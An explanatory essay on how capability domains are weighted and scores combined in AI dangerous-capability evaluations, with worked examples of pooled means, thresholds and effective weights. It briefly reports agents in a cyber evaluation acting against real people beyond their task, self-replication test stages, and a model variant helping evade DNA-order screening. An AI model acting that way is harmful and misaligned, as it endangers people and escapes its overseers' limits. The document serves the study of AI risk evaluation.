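# Weighting Domains in AI Dangerous-Capability Evaluation Suites

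## What a dangerous-capability suite is and where weights enter

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, things that could cause mass harm. Testers ask a model hard questions about viruses, have it try to break into a simulated company network, or leave it to work alone on a software project. They group related dangerous abilities into capability domains, such as biology, cyber offence (attacking computer systems) or autonomy (acting for long stretches without human direction). A task is a single item that the model attempts and a grader marks. An evaluation suite is a set of tests that testers run together on a model to reach one judgement or several related ones.

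Developers typically test whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research by itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of industry practice. Some also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. No tester has time to cover all of these domains equally well, so somebody decides which to test and how thoroughly. Those decisions affect each domain's weight, meaning how much it influences the final judgement.

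### Who runs the tests and who acts on them

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Developers publish their results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under agreements that NIST announced in May 2026, CAISI evaluates models before and after public release. Five developers take part, and CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft,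 and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Outside specialists supply the rest. METR, a non-profit, wrote RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts on research engineering tasks. SecureBio tests for biological risk. Gray Swan runs public competitions to break models' safeguards and publishes reports on 78 model releases in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

Several large developers have tied such results to decisions through a safety framework. This is a published policy that lists the domains they test, the level of capability in each that would be intolerable without protection (a threshold), and the safeguards that each threshold requires. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in a new model. It had rated earlier models "High", one level lower.

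Results can also change the model itself. SecureBio received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported back four days later. It found that one variant, which ran without the separate filters that screen for biological misuse, refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which also refused them all, and released the model on 17 November (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

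### From threat pathways to test formats

A good test begins with a threat pathway, the sequence of steps from an actor's intention to the harm. AI assistance matters most at the bottlenecks, the steps that stop most actors. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model may explain how to enrich uranium but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. The explanation helps a person working at home very little, but perhaps a good deal more if the user is a state that already has the equipment. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. CSIS also warns that the difficulty of reaching an outcome does not indicate how bad the outcome would be.

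Testers use three main formats to get at this, and they differ greatly in cost and in what they can show.

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test to run. A computer can grade them and repeat them ten times. AISI has one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, and the best models now score much higher. But question sets measure knowledge and reasoning, and a person who knows the right answer may still fail to do the work in the lab.

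Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it act. AISI's cyber ranges, for example, are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. A later, harder range, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no route planted by its builders. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed and an older one never did.

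Human uplift trials put people in the experiment. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The middle condition shows whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. Their measure of uplift is a ratio,

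U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it).

If 8% of participants succeed unaided and 24% succeed with the model, U is 3. If nobody succeeds unaided but some succeed with the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues flag that result for the closest scrutiny, since the model has enabled that group to do something it could not do unaided.

The test format can change how dangerous a model appears. AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. (This is a ratio of odds, not success rates. From a baseline of 20%, it would mean a success rate of 54%, so U would be 2.7.) Yet a separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, which CSIS cites, found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing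 the multi-stage work. A suite with only the written test would make the biology risk look greater than a suite with only the laboratory trial.

### The five points at which a weight enters

The bluntest way to weight a domain is to include it in the suite or leave it out, because an untested domain has a weight of zero. CAISI's core work covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. AISI adds autonomy, loss of human control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as a model's ability to influence people. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a White House framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. Outsiders could not check what else that framework covers, because the White House had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September 2026.

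Staff time and money set a second weight. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, while a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Nearly all of the expense went into building the test, so deciding where to assign skilled staff for those five months mattered far more than the computing bill. Effort also depends on earlier results. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who begin with cheap comparisons against older models and move to expensive simulations only where the cheap tests cannot rule out danger. This is sensible, but if a domain's cheap tests are weak, they may never prompt a closer look.

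Testing effort sometimes shifts for reasons unrelated to the danger. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which went beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work around 1 October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI did less of its most demanding cyber testing during those weeks, although nobody had concluded that cyberattacks mattered less.

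Weights also enter at a third point, the number of tasks, which is the easiest to overlook. The number depends on how easily people can write and grade items in a domain, and on what they count as one item. A cyber range that took five months to build might count as one task or, if each step earns credit, as several dozen. If it counts as one alongside AISI's 280-odd biology questions, it makes up about a third of one per cent of the total. Biology tests can also be small. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that one exploratory biology test in OpenAI's latest system card rests on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Such results are useful because no model can have read them in training, but they are hard to collect.

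Then somebody decides whether to combine the scores, and how. Many testers report the domains separately. AISI charts each one on its own, Gray Swan lists results by benchmark, and OpenAI assesses three categories one at a time in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Its conclusions, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, were "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, and "High" for AI self-improvement in only the larger of two models.

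Reporting each domain separately doesn't remove the problem, because scores are also averaged within domains. AISI gives a success rate across 11 of its 20 self-replication tasks, which cover different stages: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. The best models reached over 60% overall by the summer of 2025, but they did much better at the early stages than at the late ones. To replicate in the real world, a model has to get through all the stages in order, so how worrying 60% is depends on how many of the 11 tasks belong to each stage.

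Weights also enter at a last point, the choice of threshold for triggering action. For cyber offence, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it meets either of two conditions, one about finding and exploiting unknown flaws and one about carrying out whole attacks. Many frameworks require action as soon as any one domain reaches its threshold, regardless of the results in the others. Under such a rule, a domain with a low threshold has more influence than one with a high threshold, even if both have the same number of tasks. Setting the threshold requires judgement. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, in biology, developers may use the performance of human experts as the threshold, and infer that a bottleneck remains if a novice with the model falls well short of it. That inference assumes that people well below expert level pose little risk.

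### A suite of 100 tasks

Suppose a team builds a suite with 60 cyber tasks, 25 biology tasks and 15 autonomy tasks. The cyber tasks were quick to write and a program can grade them. The biology tasks needed specialists, and the autonomy tasks took days each to set up. The team runs a model on all 100 and reports the share it completed. If c, b and a stand for the success rates in the three domains, the pooled rate is

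0.60c + 0.25b + 0.15a.

The team has weighted the domains 60, 25 and 15, though nobody proposed or defended those figures. They are implicit weights, which are unstated and come from how many tasks or how much effort each domain received. An explicit weight is one the designers choose and write down. A domain's nominal weight is the share of a combined score that the designers explicitly assign to it.

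Two imaginary models show what the implicit weights do.

| | Cyber (60 tasks) | Biology (25 tasks) | Autonomy (15 tasks) | Pooled success rate | Average of the three domain rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 37% |
| Model B | 30% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 63% |

The models have the same pooled rate. If the team instead averages the three domain rates, Model B scores much higher. A reader who worries mainly about biological weapons would want to know about Model B's 80%, which the pooled rate doesn't show.

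Suppose the team now adds 50 more cyber tasks simply because it already has them. Cyber's share rises to 73%, while biology's falls to 17% and autonomy's to 10%. If each model does as well on the new cyber tasks as on the old ones, Model A's score rises to 57% and Model B's falls to 43%, even though neither the models nor anyone's opinion about which dangers are worst has changed.

Averaging the three domain rates also weights the domains. Each gets one third, which needs a reason too, and the result depends on where the designers drew the boundaries. If they split cyber into two domains, cyber would get half the total weight. The advantage of averaging is that the weights are visible and people can argue about them. The uplift ratio U has a similar limit. Vaccaro and colleagues value it because it has no units and so permits comparison across domains. But U is the same for a fivefold gain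 in defacing websites and a fivefold gain in growing a pathogen, even though the two gains are not equally dangerous.

### Importance and test quality

The weight a domain deserves depends on facts about the world, such as how bad the harm would be, how many people might attempt it, and how far AI removes the obstacles that now stop them. Evidence about how well a test measures the domain is poor evidence about how much weight the domain deserves, and vice versa.

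Cyber offence has some of the most realistic tests, but even these have gaps. In the spring of 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login credentials. The error is a reason to read that result with care, but it has no bearing on how much damage a cyberattack can do.

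Biology has the harder problem, since no one can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen. Researchers use harmless stand-ins and hope that performance carries over. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a stand-in should predict performance on similar tasks with an R² above about 0.25 before anyone relies on it. At that threshold, it explains only about a quarter of the variation in results, which is a modest standard for a test that may be used to decide whether a model is safe to release. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers often do too little to check whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure.

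When biology tests are poor, it is better to record the domain's importance separately, report the uncertainty in its score, and spend money on improving the tests than to change biology's share of the suite. Cutting that share treats a domain that is hard to measure as if it were safe, and raising it makes more of the combined score depend on tests that few people trust.

The number of tasks in a domain affects both the precision of its measured pass rate and, in a pooled score, its weight, so the two are easy to confuse. If tasks are independent and a model passes half of them, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured rate) is about 6 percentage points for the 60 cyber tasks, 10 for the 25 biology tasks and 13 for the 15 autonomy tasks. The team therefore has good reason to write more autonomy tasks even if it thinks autonomy is the least important domain,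 but in a pooled score this would also raise autonomy's weight. If the team calculates each domain's rate first and then applies stated weights, it can add tasks for precision without changing how much each domain counts. More tasks will not help if they test the wrong thing, however. For example, another thousand written questions would not show whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

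## How weights act on a combined score

Combining several domain scores into one requires a formula as well as a set of weights. The formula determines whether a low score in one domain can offset a high score in another. When the purpose is to catch dangerous models, the choice of formula can matter more than the weights.

An example with two new imaginary models shows why. Model A scores an alarming 90 out of 100 in biology, but only 10 in cyber and 20 in autonomy. Model B scores a middling 45 in all three.

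### Four ways to combine three scores

Let b, c and a be a model's scores in biology, cyber and autonomy, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1 and thresholds t₁, t₂ and t₃. In this table, both means use equal weights and every threshold is 70.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | w₁b + w₂c + w₃a | 40 | 45 |
| Weighted geometric mean | b^w₁ × c^w₂ × a^w₃ | 26 | 45 |
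| Maximum | the largest of b, c and a | 90 | 45 |
| Threshold rule | act if b ≥ t₁, c ≥ t₂ or a ≥ t₃ | act | do not act |

The weighted mean is a compensatory rule, meaning that a high result in one domain can make up for a low one in another, and the rate is fixed. In *Ratings and rankings*, a study of indices such as university league tables, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out that the ratio of two weights is the number of points one component must rise to offset a one-point fall in another. With equal weights, a model that loses 35 points in biology and gains 35 in cyber keeps the same score, whether its biology score fell from 90 to 55 or from 35 to 0. Anyone who applies this rule to dangerous capabilities assumes that the overall danger also stays the same in both cases.

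Changing the weights can reverse the ranking. If biology has weight w₁ and the other two domains split the rest equally, Model A scores 90w₁ + 15(1 − w₁), or 15 + 75w₁, while Model B still scores 45. Model A therefore ranks higher once biology's weight exceeds 0.40. Two analysts who gave biology weights of 0.35 and 0.45 would disagree about which model is more dangerous, even though they nearly agree on how important biology is.

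The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores, so the effect of a change depends on its percentage size rather than its size in points. For Model A, a rise from 10 to 11 in cyber, its weakest domain, cancels a fall from 90 to about 82 in biology, its strongest. Biology's weight would have to exceed 0.63 for Model A to score higher than Model B. A zero in any domain makes the whole score zero, so a model with 100 in biology, 100 in cyber and 0 in autonomy would appear harmless.

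People who build welfare indices sometimes want a low score in one area to pull down the total. The United Nations changed its Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a country's high income could not so easily offset poor health or schooling. In a danger index, however, the high scores are the cause for concern, and a geometric mean plays them down.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that contains both means as special cases. For three domains with equal weights it is

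[(b^p + c^p + a^p) / 3]^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls to 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest score. Fourati applied it to GPT-5's scores in ten areas of cognition, such as memory and reasoning, and got 58 at p = 1, 16 at p = 0 and 0 at p = −1. The 16 depends on a tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for any zero; without it, the geometric mean would also be 0. A low p suits Fourati's question of whether a system is generally intelligent, because a severe weakness counts against that. Someone looking for danger should raise p instead. Model A scores 54 at p = 2 and 63 at p = 3, and approaches 90 as p grows. It passes Model B when p is only about 1.3.

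Low scores do matter within a single threat pathway, such as AISI's four stages of self-replication. A model that succeeds at those stages with probabilities of 90%, 90%, 60% and 10% averages 62.5%. If the stages are independent, however, its chance of completing all four is the product of those probabilities, about 5%. Multiplying therefore makes sense within a pathway but much less sense across separate pathways, because a person who can make a pathogen does not also need to break into a network.

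Taking the maximum allows no compensation between domains, so Model A scores 90 however low its cyber and autonomy scores are. But this rule treats a 90 in biology as equal to a 90 in cyber, even though either score would have been lower on a harder set of questions.

A threshold rule avoids the difficulty by setting a separate threshold for each domain. This is equivalent to dividing each score by its domain's threshold and acting if the largest result reaches 1. Halving a domain's threshold therefore has the same effect as doubling every score in that domain. With a biology threshold of 70, only Model A triggers action. If the team lowered the cyber threshold to 40, Model B would trigger it too.

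Threshold rules have drawbacks too. A model that scores 69 in every domain crosses no threshold, even though it might be more useful than Model A in an attack that needs some biology, hacking and independent planning. False alarms also become more likely as a suite adds domains. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of crossing any one threshold by luck, its chance of crossing at least one is 14% with three independent domains and 40% with ten. A team can retest before acting, which takes time, or raise the thresholds, which makes it more likely to miss a dangerous model. Even so, a threshold rule suits a release decision better than a mean does, because Model A's weakness at hacking doesn't make its biology capability any less dangerous.

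### Nominal and effective weights

Equal nominal weights rarely give domains equal influence. Suppose a suite averages two domains, biology and cyber, whose scores are uncorrelated across models. The standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 5 points in biology and 20 in cyber. For uncorrelated domains, a domain's share of the variance in the combined score is

wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …),

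where σᵢ is the standard deviation of domain i. The equal weights cancel, leaving 20² / (5² + 20²), or 400/425. Cyber supplies about 94% of the variance, so the combined ranking is close to a ranking on cyber alone. To give the domains equal influence, the team would need weights of 0.8 for biology and 0.2 for cyber.

Spread depends partly on how the team scales its scores. The Shanghai university ranking, one of the indices that Paruolo and colleagues examined, gives the best institution 100 on each component and scales the rest in proportion. Scaled this way, Model A would score 100 in biology, 22 in cyber and 44 in autonomy, and Model B would score 50, 100 and 100. Model A would then rank higher only if biology's weight exceeded 0.57, up from 0.40. A weight of 0.50 would put Model A ahead on the original scale and Model B ahead on the new one, so the effect of a weight depends on the scale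 used.

Even when all domains have the same variance, correlations between them affect how much each one influences the combined score. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who adjusts publications, teaching and administration to the same variance and weights them equally. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the combined score is then 0.66 for both teaching and administration but 0.23 for publications, so the dean has unintentionally made publications count about a third as much as teaching.

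In a dangerous-capability suite, cyber and autonomy tasks both favour a model that can complete a long job on a computer. If scores in those two domains rise and fall together while biology scores move separately, biology could have less influence on the combined score than either, even if all three have equal nominal weights.

Researchers measure this influence in more than one way. In psychological testing, a component's effective weight is the covariance between its weighted score and the combined score, divided by the variance of the combined score. Effective weights add up to 1, but some can be negative. Paruolo and colleagues instead measure the fraction by which the variance of the combined score would fall, on average, if one component were constant. This measure is never negative and allows for nonlinear relationships. When components are correlated, however, the values can add up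 to more than 1, so Paruolo and colleagues rescale them before comparing them with nominal weights.

They tried this on six published indices and found that nominal weights rarely matched influence. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to three more. The table shows some of the gaps between weight and influence.

| Index and component | Nominal weight | Share of influence | Source |
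|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education ranking: staff-student ratio | 20% | 9% | Paruolo and colleagues |
| Resource Governance Index: reporting practices | 40% | 30% | Becker and colleagues |
| Resource Governance Index: safeguards and quality controls | 20% | 28% | Becker and colleagues |
| Good Country Index: international peace and security | 14% | 2% | Becker and colleagues |

The Resource Governance Index rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and minerals. Its designers gave reporting practices twice the weight of safeguards, but the two had almost the same influence on the score because they are strongly correlated. Becker and colleagues searched for weights that would produce the intended two-to-one ratio of influence and got 1.30 for reporting and −0.46 for safeguards, which would lower a country's score for having better safeguards. When they ruled out negative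 weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting, and they still could not achieve the intended ratio. Paruolo and colleagues got negative weights for four of the five indices on which they tried the same exercise. Similarly, if biology scores in an AI suite closely track cyber scores, doubling the weight of biology may barely change the rankings.

Negative correlations cause worse problems. The peace and security component of the Good Country Index has so little influence because countries that do well on it tend to do badly on the rest. Becker and colleagues recall a similar problem with the Sustainable Society Index, which led to the conclusion that its components should be shown side by side on a scoreboard and not added up. Safety work could create this pattern in AI models. If developers removed dangerous biology from the training data of their most capable models, biology scores would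 fall while cyber scores rose, and an average of the two might barely move.

Effective weight describes only differences between models, so it is a limited guide to choosing weights. If every model scores between 93 and 97 in biology, biology has almost no effective weight in the ranking, yet every model may be past the danger threshold. Rescaling those scores to match the spread in other domains would turn a trivial two-point gap into a large one and make each model's score depend on which other models the team had tested.

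Poor measurement can raise a domain's effective weight as well. In the suite of 100 tasks, the chance error was about 6 points in cyber and 13 in autonomy. If models' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points in both domains and are uncorrelated, the variance of the measured scores is 10² + 6² = 136 in cyber and 10² + 13² = 269 in autonomy. Autonomy would then supply about two-thirds of the variance in an equally weighted average, only because the team had measured it less precisely.

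### The case for equal weights

Index builders can choose nominal weights in many ways. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), prepared with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives technical guidelines for the whole process of building an index. In *Step 5*, a set of slides from the Centre's training on the subject, Kovacic lists equal weights alongside statistical methods such as principal component analysis and data envelopment analysis, and warns that no single method suits every case.

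Principal component analysis picks the weights that capture as much of the variation between units as possible. Paruolo and colleagues object that such weights do not reflect anybody's view of what matters. Data envelopment analysis gives each unit the weights that maximize its score relative to the others. With danger scores, that would mean judging each model mainly on its most dangerous domain, which is similar to taking its maximum domain score. Other index builders ask experts or the public to supply the weights.

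Equal weighting is a defensible choice. In 1976 the statistician Howard Wainer showed that replacing the best-fitting weights in a prediction formula with equal ones usually loses little accuracy, provided that the predictors share a scale and all point in the same direction. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that equally weighted formulas tend to predict better than experts who combine the same information by judgement. Because they are not fitted to data, equal weights also do not pick up chance patterns in a small sample.

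The argument depends heavily on positive correlations. Take three domains with the same spread, in which every pair has the correlation r, and compare an equally weighted score with one that uses the 60, 25 and 15 weights of the earlier suite. The correlation between the two combined scores is

√[(1 + 2r) / (3 × (0.445 × (1 − r) + r))],

where 0.445 is the sum of the squared weights. If r is 0.7, the two scores have a correlation of 0.98, and arguing about the weights is mostly a waste of time. If the domains are unrelated, it drops to 0.87. If r is −0.3, it is 0.69, and the choice of weights will change many positions.

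The 2009 Human Development Index is a favourable case. Its four components had an average correlation of 0.74, and all four had about the same influence on the index despite nominal weights ranging from 11% to 33%. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". AI benchmarks may often behave in the same way. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models' results across many general benchmarks vary along only a few dimensions, sometimes almost a single one. A model that does better on one of these benchmarks usually does better on most of the others.

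As in the suite of 100 tasks, the result depends on which units are weighted equally. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* gives each of its 166 indicators the same weight to avoid subjective bias. Because 57 of them concern the environment, that domain makes up 34% of the index. The paper also publishes the results for each indicator, because averaging smooths out bad ones.

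Wainer and Dawes were writing about prediction, where a researcher can compare a formula's results with what happened later, such as students' grades. Nobody has a record of AI-enabled catastrophes large enough to fit weights to. That strengthens the practical case for equal weights, since no better-fitting ones are available, but it also means that nobody can check how much accuracy equal weights lose.

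The case for equal weights is much stronger for rankings than for alarms. Even with a correlation of 0.98 across 100 models, one model can have a biology score far out of line with the rest, and an alarm is meant to detect that model. Model A, with 90 in biology and 10 in cyber, breaks the pattern that makes equal weights safe, and an equally weighted mean ranks it below Model B.

### Diverse suites and unstable rankings

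Designers of dangerous-capability suites deliberately choose domains that differ from one another. Zhang and Hardt (2024) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that this makes any overall ranking fragile. They treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They call a benchmark diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and sensitive if changes that should not matter can reorder the overall ranking.

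For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on that task towards the level of guessing. The models keep their order on the task, but the gaps between their scores shrink, which reduces the task's effective weight. They then searched for the mixture of noise across tasks, in effect a set of weights, that would change the overall ranking most.

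The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 on one measure of reordering and 0.77 on another. In OpenLLM, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, some model could move 86% of the length of the ranking. In SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike, the largest possible move was 33%. These are worst cases, and a typical change of weights would reorder the models less. The benchmarks also measure general ability rather than danger. But biology, cyber and autonomy are at least as varied as the tasks in OpenLLM, so a ranking of models across all three will probably depend on the weights.

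Some benchmarks avoid problems of scale by averaging each model's ranks across domains instead of its scores. By this method, Model B beats Model A, with an average rank of 1.33 against 1.67. Suppose the team then tests two more models that score 70 and 60 in biology and are both weaker than Model A in cyber and autonomy. Model A's ranks do not change, but Model B drops from second to fourth in biology. Its average rank becomes 2, which puts it behind Model A even though neither model has changed.

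This happens with real data too. Gordienko and colleagues ranked models on accuracy, speed and brevity in 57 academic subjects, and in 44 of them they could reverse the order of two models by adding another. In one of those subjects, adding a model less accurate than all 15 already there moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

Comparing each pair of models by majority vote across the measures removes that dependence but can produce a circle. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind if it must handle any possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues argue that real benchmarks produce more orderly rankings than that. One condition that guarantees a consistent order under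 majority voting is that the models can be placed along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This condition held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, about 41%, so a team would have to check its own data before relying on it.

A more basic flaw of ranks for safety decisions is that they depend on which other models are compared. A developer deciding whether to release Model A needs to know whether it is dangerous, and that doesn't change when two other biology-specialist models are released. Comparing Model A's score with a fixed threshold gives the same result before and after their release.

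### Spending effort where it could change a decision

The weights in a combined score are a poor guide to how a team should divide its time. A domain may be extremely important and still need no further tests, because the answer is already clear. Decision theorists deal with this through the value of information:

value of a test = (chance that its result changes the decision) × (loss avoided if it does) − (cost of the test).

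Suppose a third model takes the suite of 100 tasks, and the team will add safeguards if the model's true success rate in any domain is 70% or more. The model passes 16 of the 25 biology tasks (64%), 12 of the 60 cyber tasks (20%) and 8 of the 15 autonomy tasks (53%). All three scores are below 70%, but they contain chance error. The probability that the true rate is at least 70% is roughly 27% in biology and 10% in autonomy. In cyber, the probability based on chance error alone is practically zero, but the team sets it at 1% in case the cyber tasks understate what the model can do.

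Assume a follow-up test in any domain would settle the question. The losses and staff time below are invented, and the losses avoided are net of the cost of the safeguards.

| Domain | Chance of changing the decision | Loss avoided if it does | Expected gain | Staff-months | Gain per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 27% | $100 million | $27 million | 9 | $3 million |
| Cyber | 1% | $400 million | $4 million | 2 | $2 million |
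| Autonomy | 10% | $100 million | $10 million | 2 | $5 million |

If each staff-month costs the same, the team should test autonomy first and biology next. Cyber has the largest potential loss but comes last, because another test there would probably just confirm what the team already believes. If the team had weighted the domains by importance alone, it would have tested cyber first.

Model A needs few extra biology tasks for the same reason. Its score of 90 is so far above the threshold that more of the same questions would almost certainly not change the decision. A different kind of test might still be worthwhile if it could show that high scores do not carry over to real laboratory work, since the developer could then drop unnecessary safeguards. If a developer intends to release a model whatever the results, every test has a value of zero or less under the formula.

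The method's weak point is its probabilities. The 27% and the 10% come from counting tasks, but the 1% for cyber is a guess about whether the tests miss something. If the true figure is 3%, the gain from cyber testing rises to $6 million per staff-month and cyber moves from last place to first. Before committing nine months to biology, the team might do well to spend a few days giving the model better tools and more attempts on the cyber tasks it failed, to check whether 1% is roughly right.

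## Occupational examinations as a model, and why AI systems do not fit it

Index builders use equal weights when they have no good reason to prefer others. A board that examines nurses or electricians has a reason, because it can study what they do at work and use the findings to decide how much of the examination each subject gets. This is called a job analysis, and boards use it widely. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman, in a chapter for the OECD, report that 28% of American workers held a licence or certificate in 2013, and 43% of workers in the European Union in 2015. Researchers have checked parts of job analysis against outside data, so its weaknesses are fairly well known.

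### From a list of tasks to a set of percentages

Job analysts treat a job as a set of tasks, and an examination tests a sample of them. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), on testing in the American armed services, calls the full set the "job content universe". Test developers may have to leave some tasks out of the examination for safety reasons, and the same problem arises in testing AI systems for biological weapons capabilities.

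A panel of experienced practitioners starts by listing the tasks. Prometric's *An Introduction To Best Practices*, a testing company's guide, describes a multi-day meeting where the panel revises a draft list. The board then surveys a larger group of practitioners about the list, usually asking how often they do each task and how important it is. It asks both because, as Stone explains, a task's frequency does not necessarily show how critical it is.

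USA Staffing's *Sample Job Analysis Worksheets*, which American government agencies use for hiring, have typical rating scales. Importance runs from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important), and frequency from 1 (every few months to yearly) to 5 (hourly or more often).

Thompson, in *What is Job Task Analysis?*, describes the arithmetic that follows. The analyst combines the two ratings for each task by multiplying or adding them, sums the results in each domain and divides by the total. With multiplication, the formula is

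weight of a domain = (sum of importance × frequency for the tasks in that domain) / (sum of importance × frequency for all tasks).

Suppose a board is designing an examination for lifeguards, and the average ratings come out as follows.

| Domain | Task | Importance | Frequency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Watch the water | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Supervision | Enforce the pool rules | 3 | 5 | 15 |
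| Upkeep | Test the chlorine | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Upkeep | Clear the poolside | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Emergencies | Rescue a drowning swimmer | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Emergencies | Resuscitate a swimmer | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The products add up to 72. Supervision gets 40/72 of the examination, or 56%, upkeep gets 31% and emergencies get 14%.

A committee of experts then reviews the percentages and changes those it finds unreasonable. Here it would surely move marks from upkeep to emergencies. The final document, called a test blueprint, sets how much emphasis question writers give each domain. According to Brucia, Dwyer and Foley in *Advancements in job analysis and content outline development*, the American Board of Pediatrics, which certifies children's doctors, makes its blueprints detailed enough that the smallest category gets about one question per examination.

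### Rare disasters on a five-point scale

The lifeguard example shows what is wrong with multiplying importance by frequency. Clearing the poolside scores 10 (2 × 5), while rescuing a drowning swimmer scores 5 (5 × 1). The order depends on how the analyst combines the ratings. Brucia and colleagues mention composites that count criticality twice before adding frequency, which would put the rescue first.

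| Rule | Clear the poolside | Rescue a swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Importance × frequency | 10 | 5 |
| Importance + frequency | 7 | 6 |
| 2 × importance + frequency | 9 | 11 |

Multiplying is reasonable, because expected loss is also the product of how often something goes wrong and how much harm it does. The error comes from the five-point scale, which compresses both quantities and, in this case, compresses harm far more. A lifeguard might clear the poolside 2,000 times a year and rescue one swimmer. Suppose each task goes wrong 1% of the time, a badly cleared poolside costs $50, and a failed rescue causes a death, valued at $10 million. The expected loss is then $1,000 a year for the poolside and $100,000 for the rescue, but the formula gives the rescue half the weight of the poolside.

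For dangerous capabilities, the compression would be worse. An attack that killed a million people and one that closed a company's website for a day could be at most four points apart on importance. If respondents thought the website attack was common and the deadly one almost unknown, the website attack could easily get more of the suite.

Another problem with summing by domain is that a domain's weight depends on how finely the panel divides the work. If the panel lists the rescue as three tasks (entering the water, towing the swimmer and lifting the swimmer out) and each scores 5, emergencies rise from 14% of the examination to 24%. Task counts create implicit weights in an AI suite in the same way. With a job analysis, the weights still depend on a count, but of the tasks listed rather than the questions.

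### How well the ratings hold up

The American Board of Pediatrics compared several rating scales in surveys of three specialties. General paediatricians, the largest group, rated 225 areas of knowledge. Their ratings of frequency and of the harm that ignorance would cause correlated at −0.17, so Stone is right that one cannot substitute for the other. In cardiology and neonatology, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.40.

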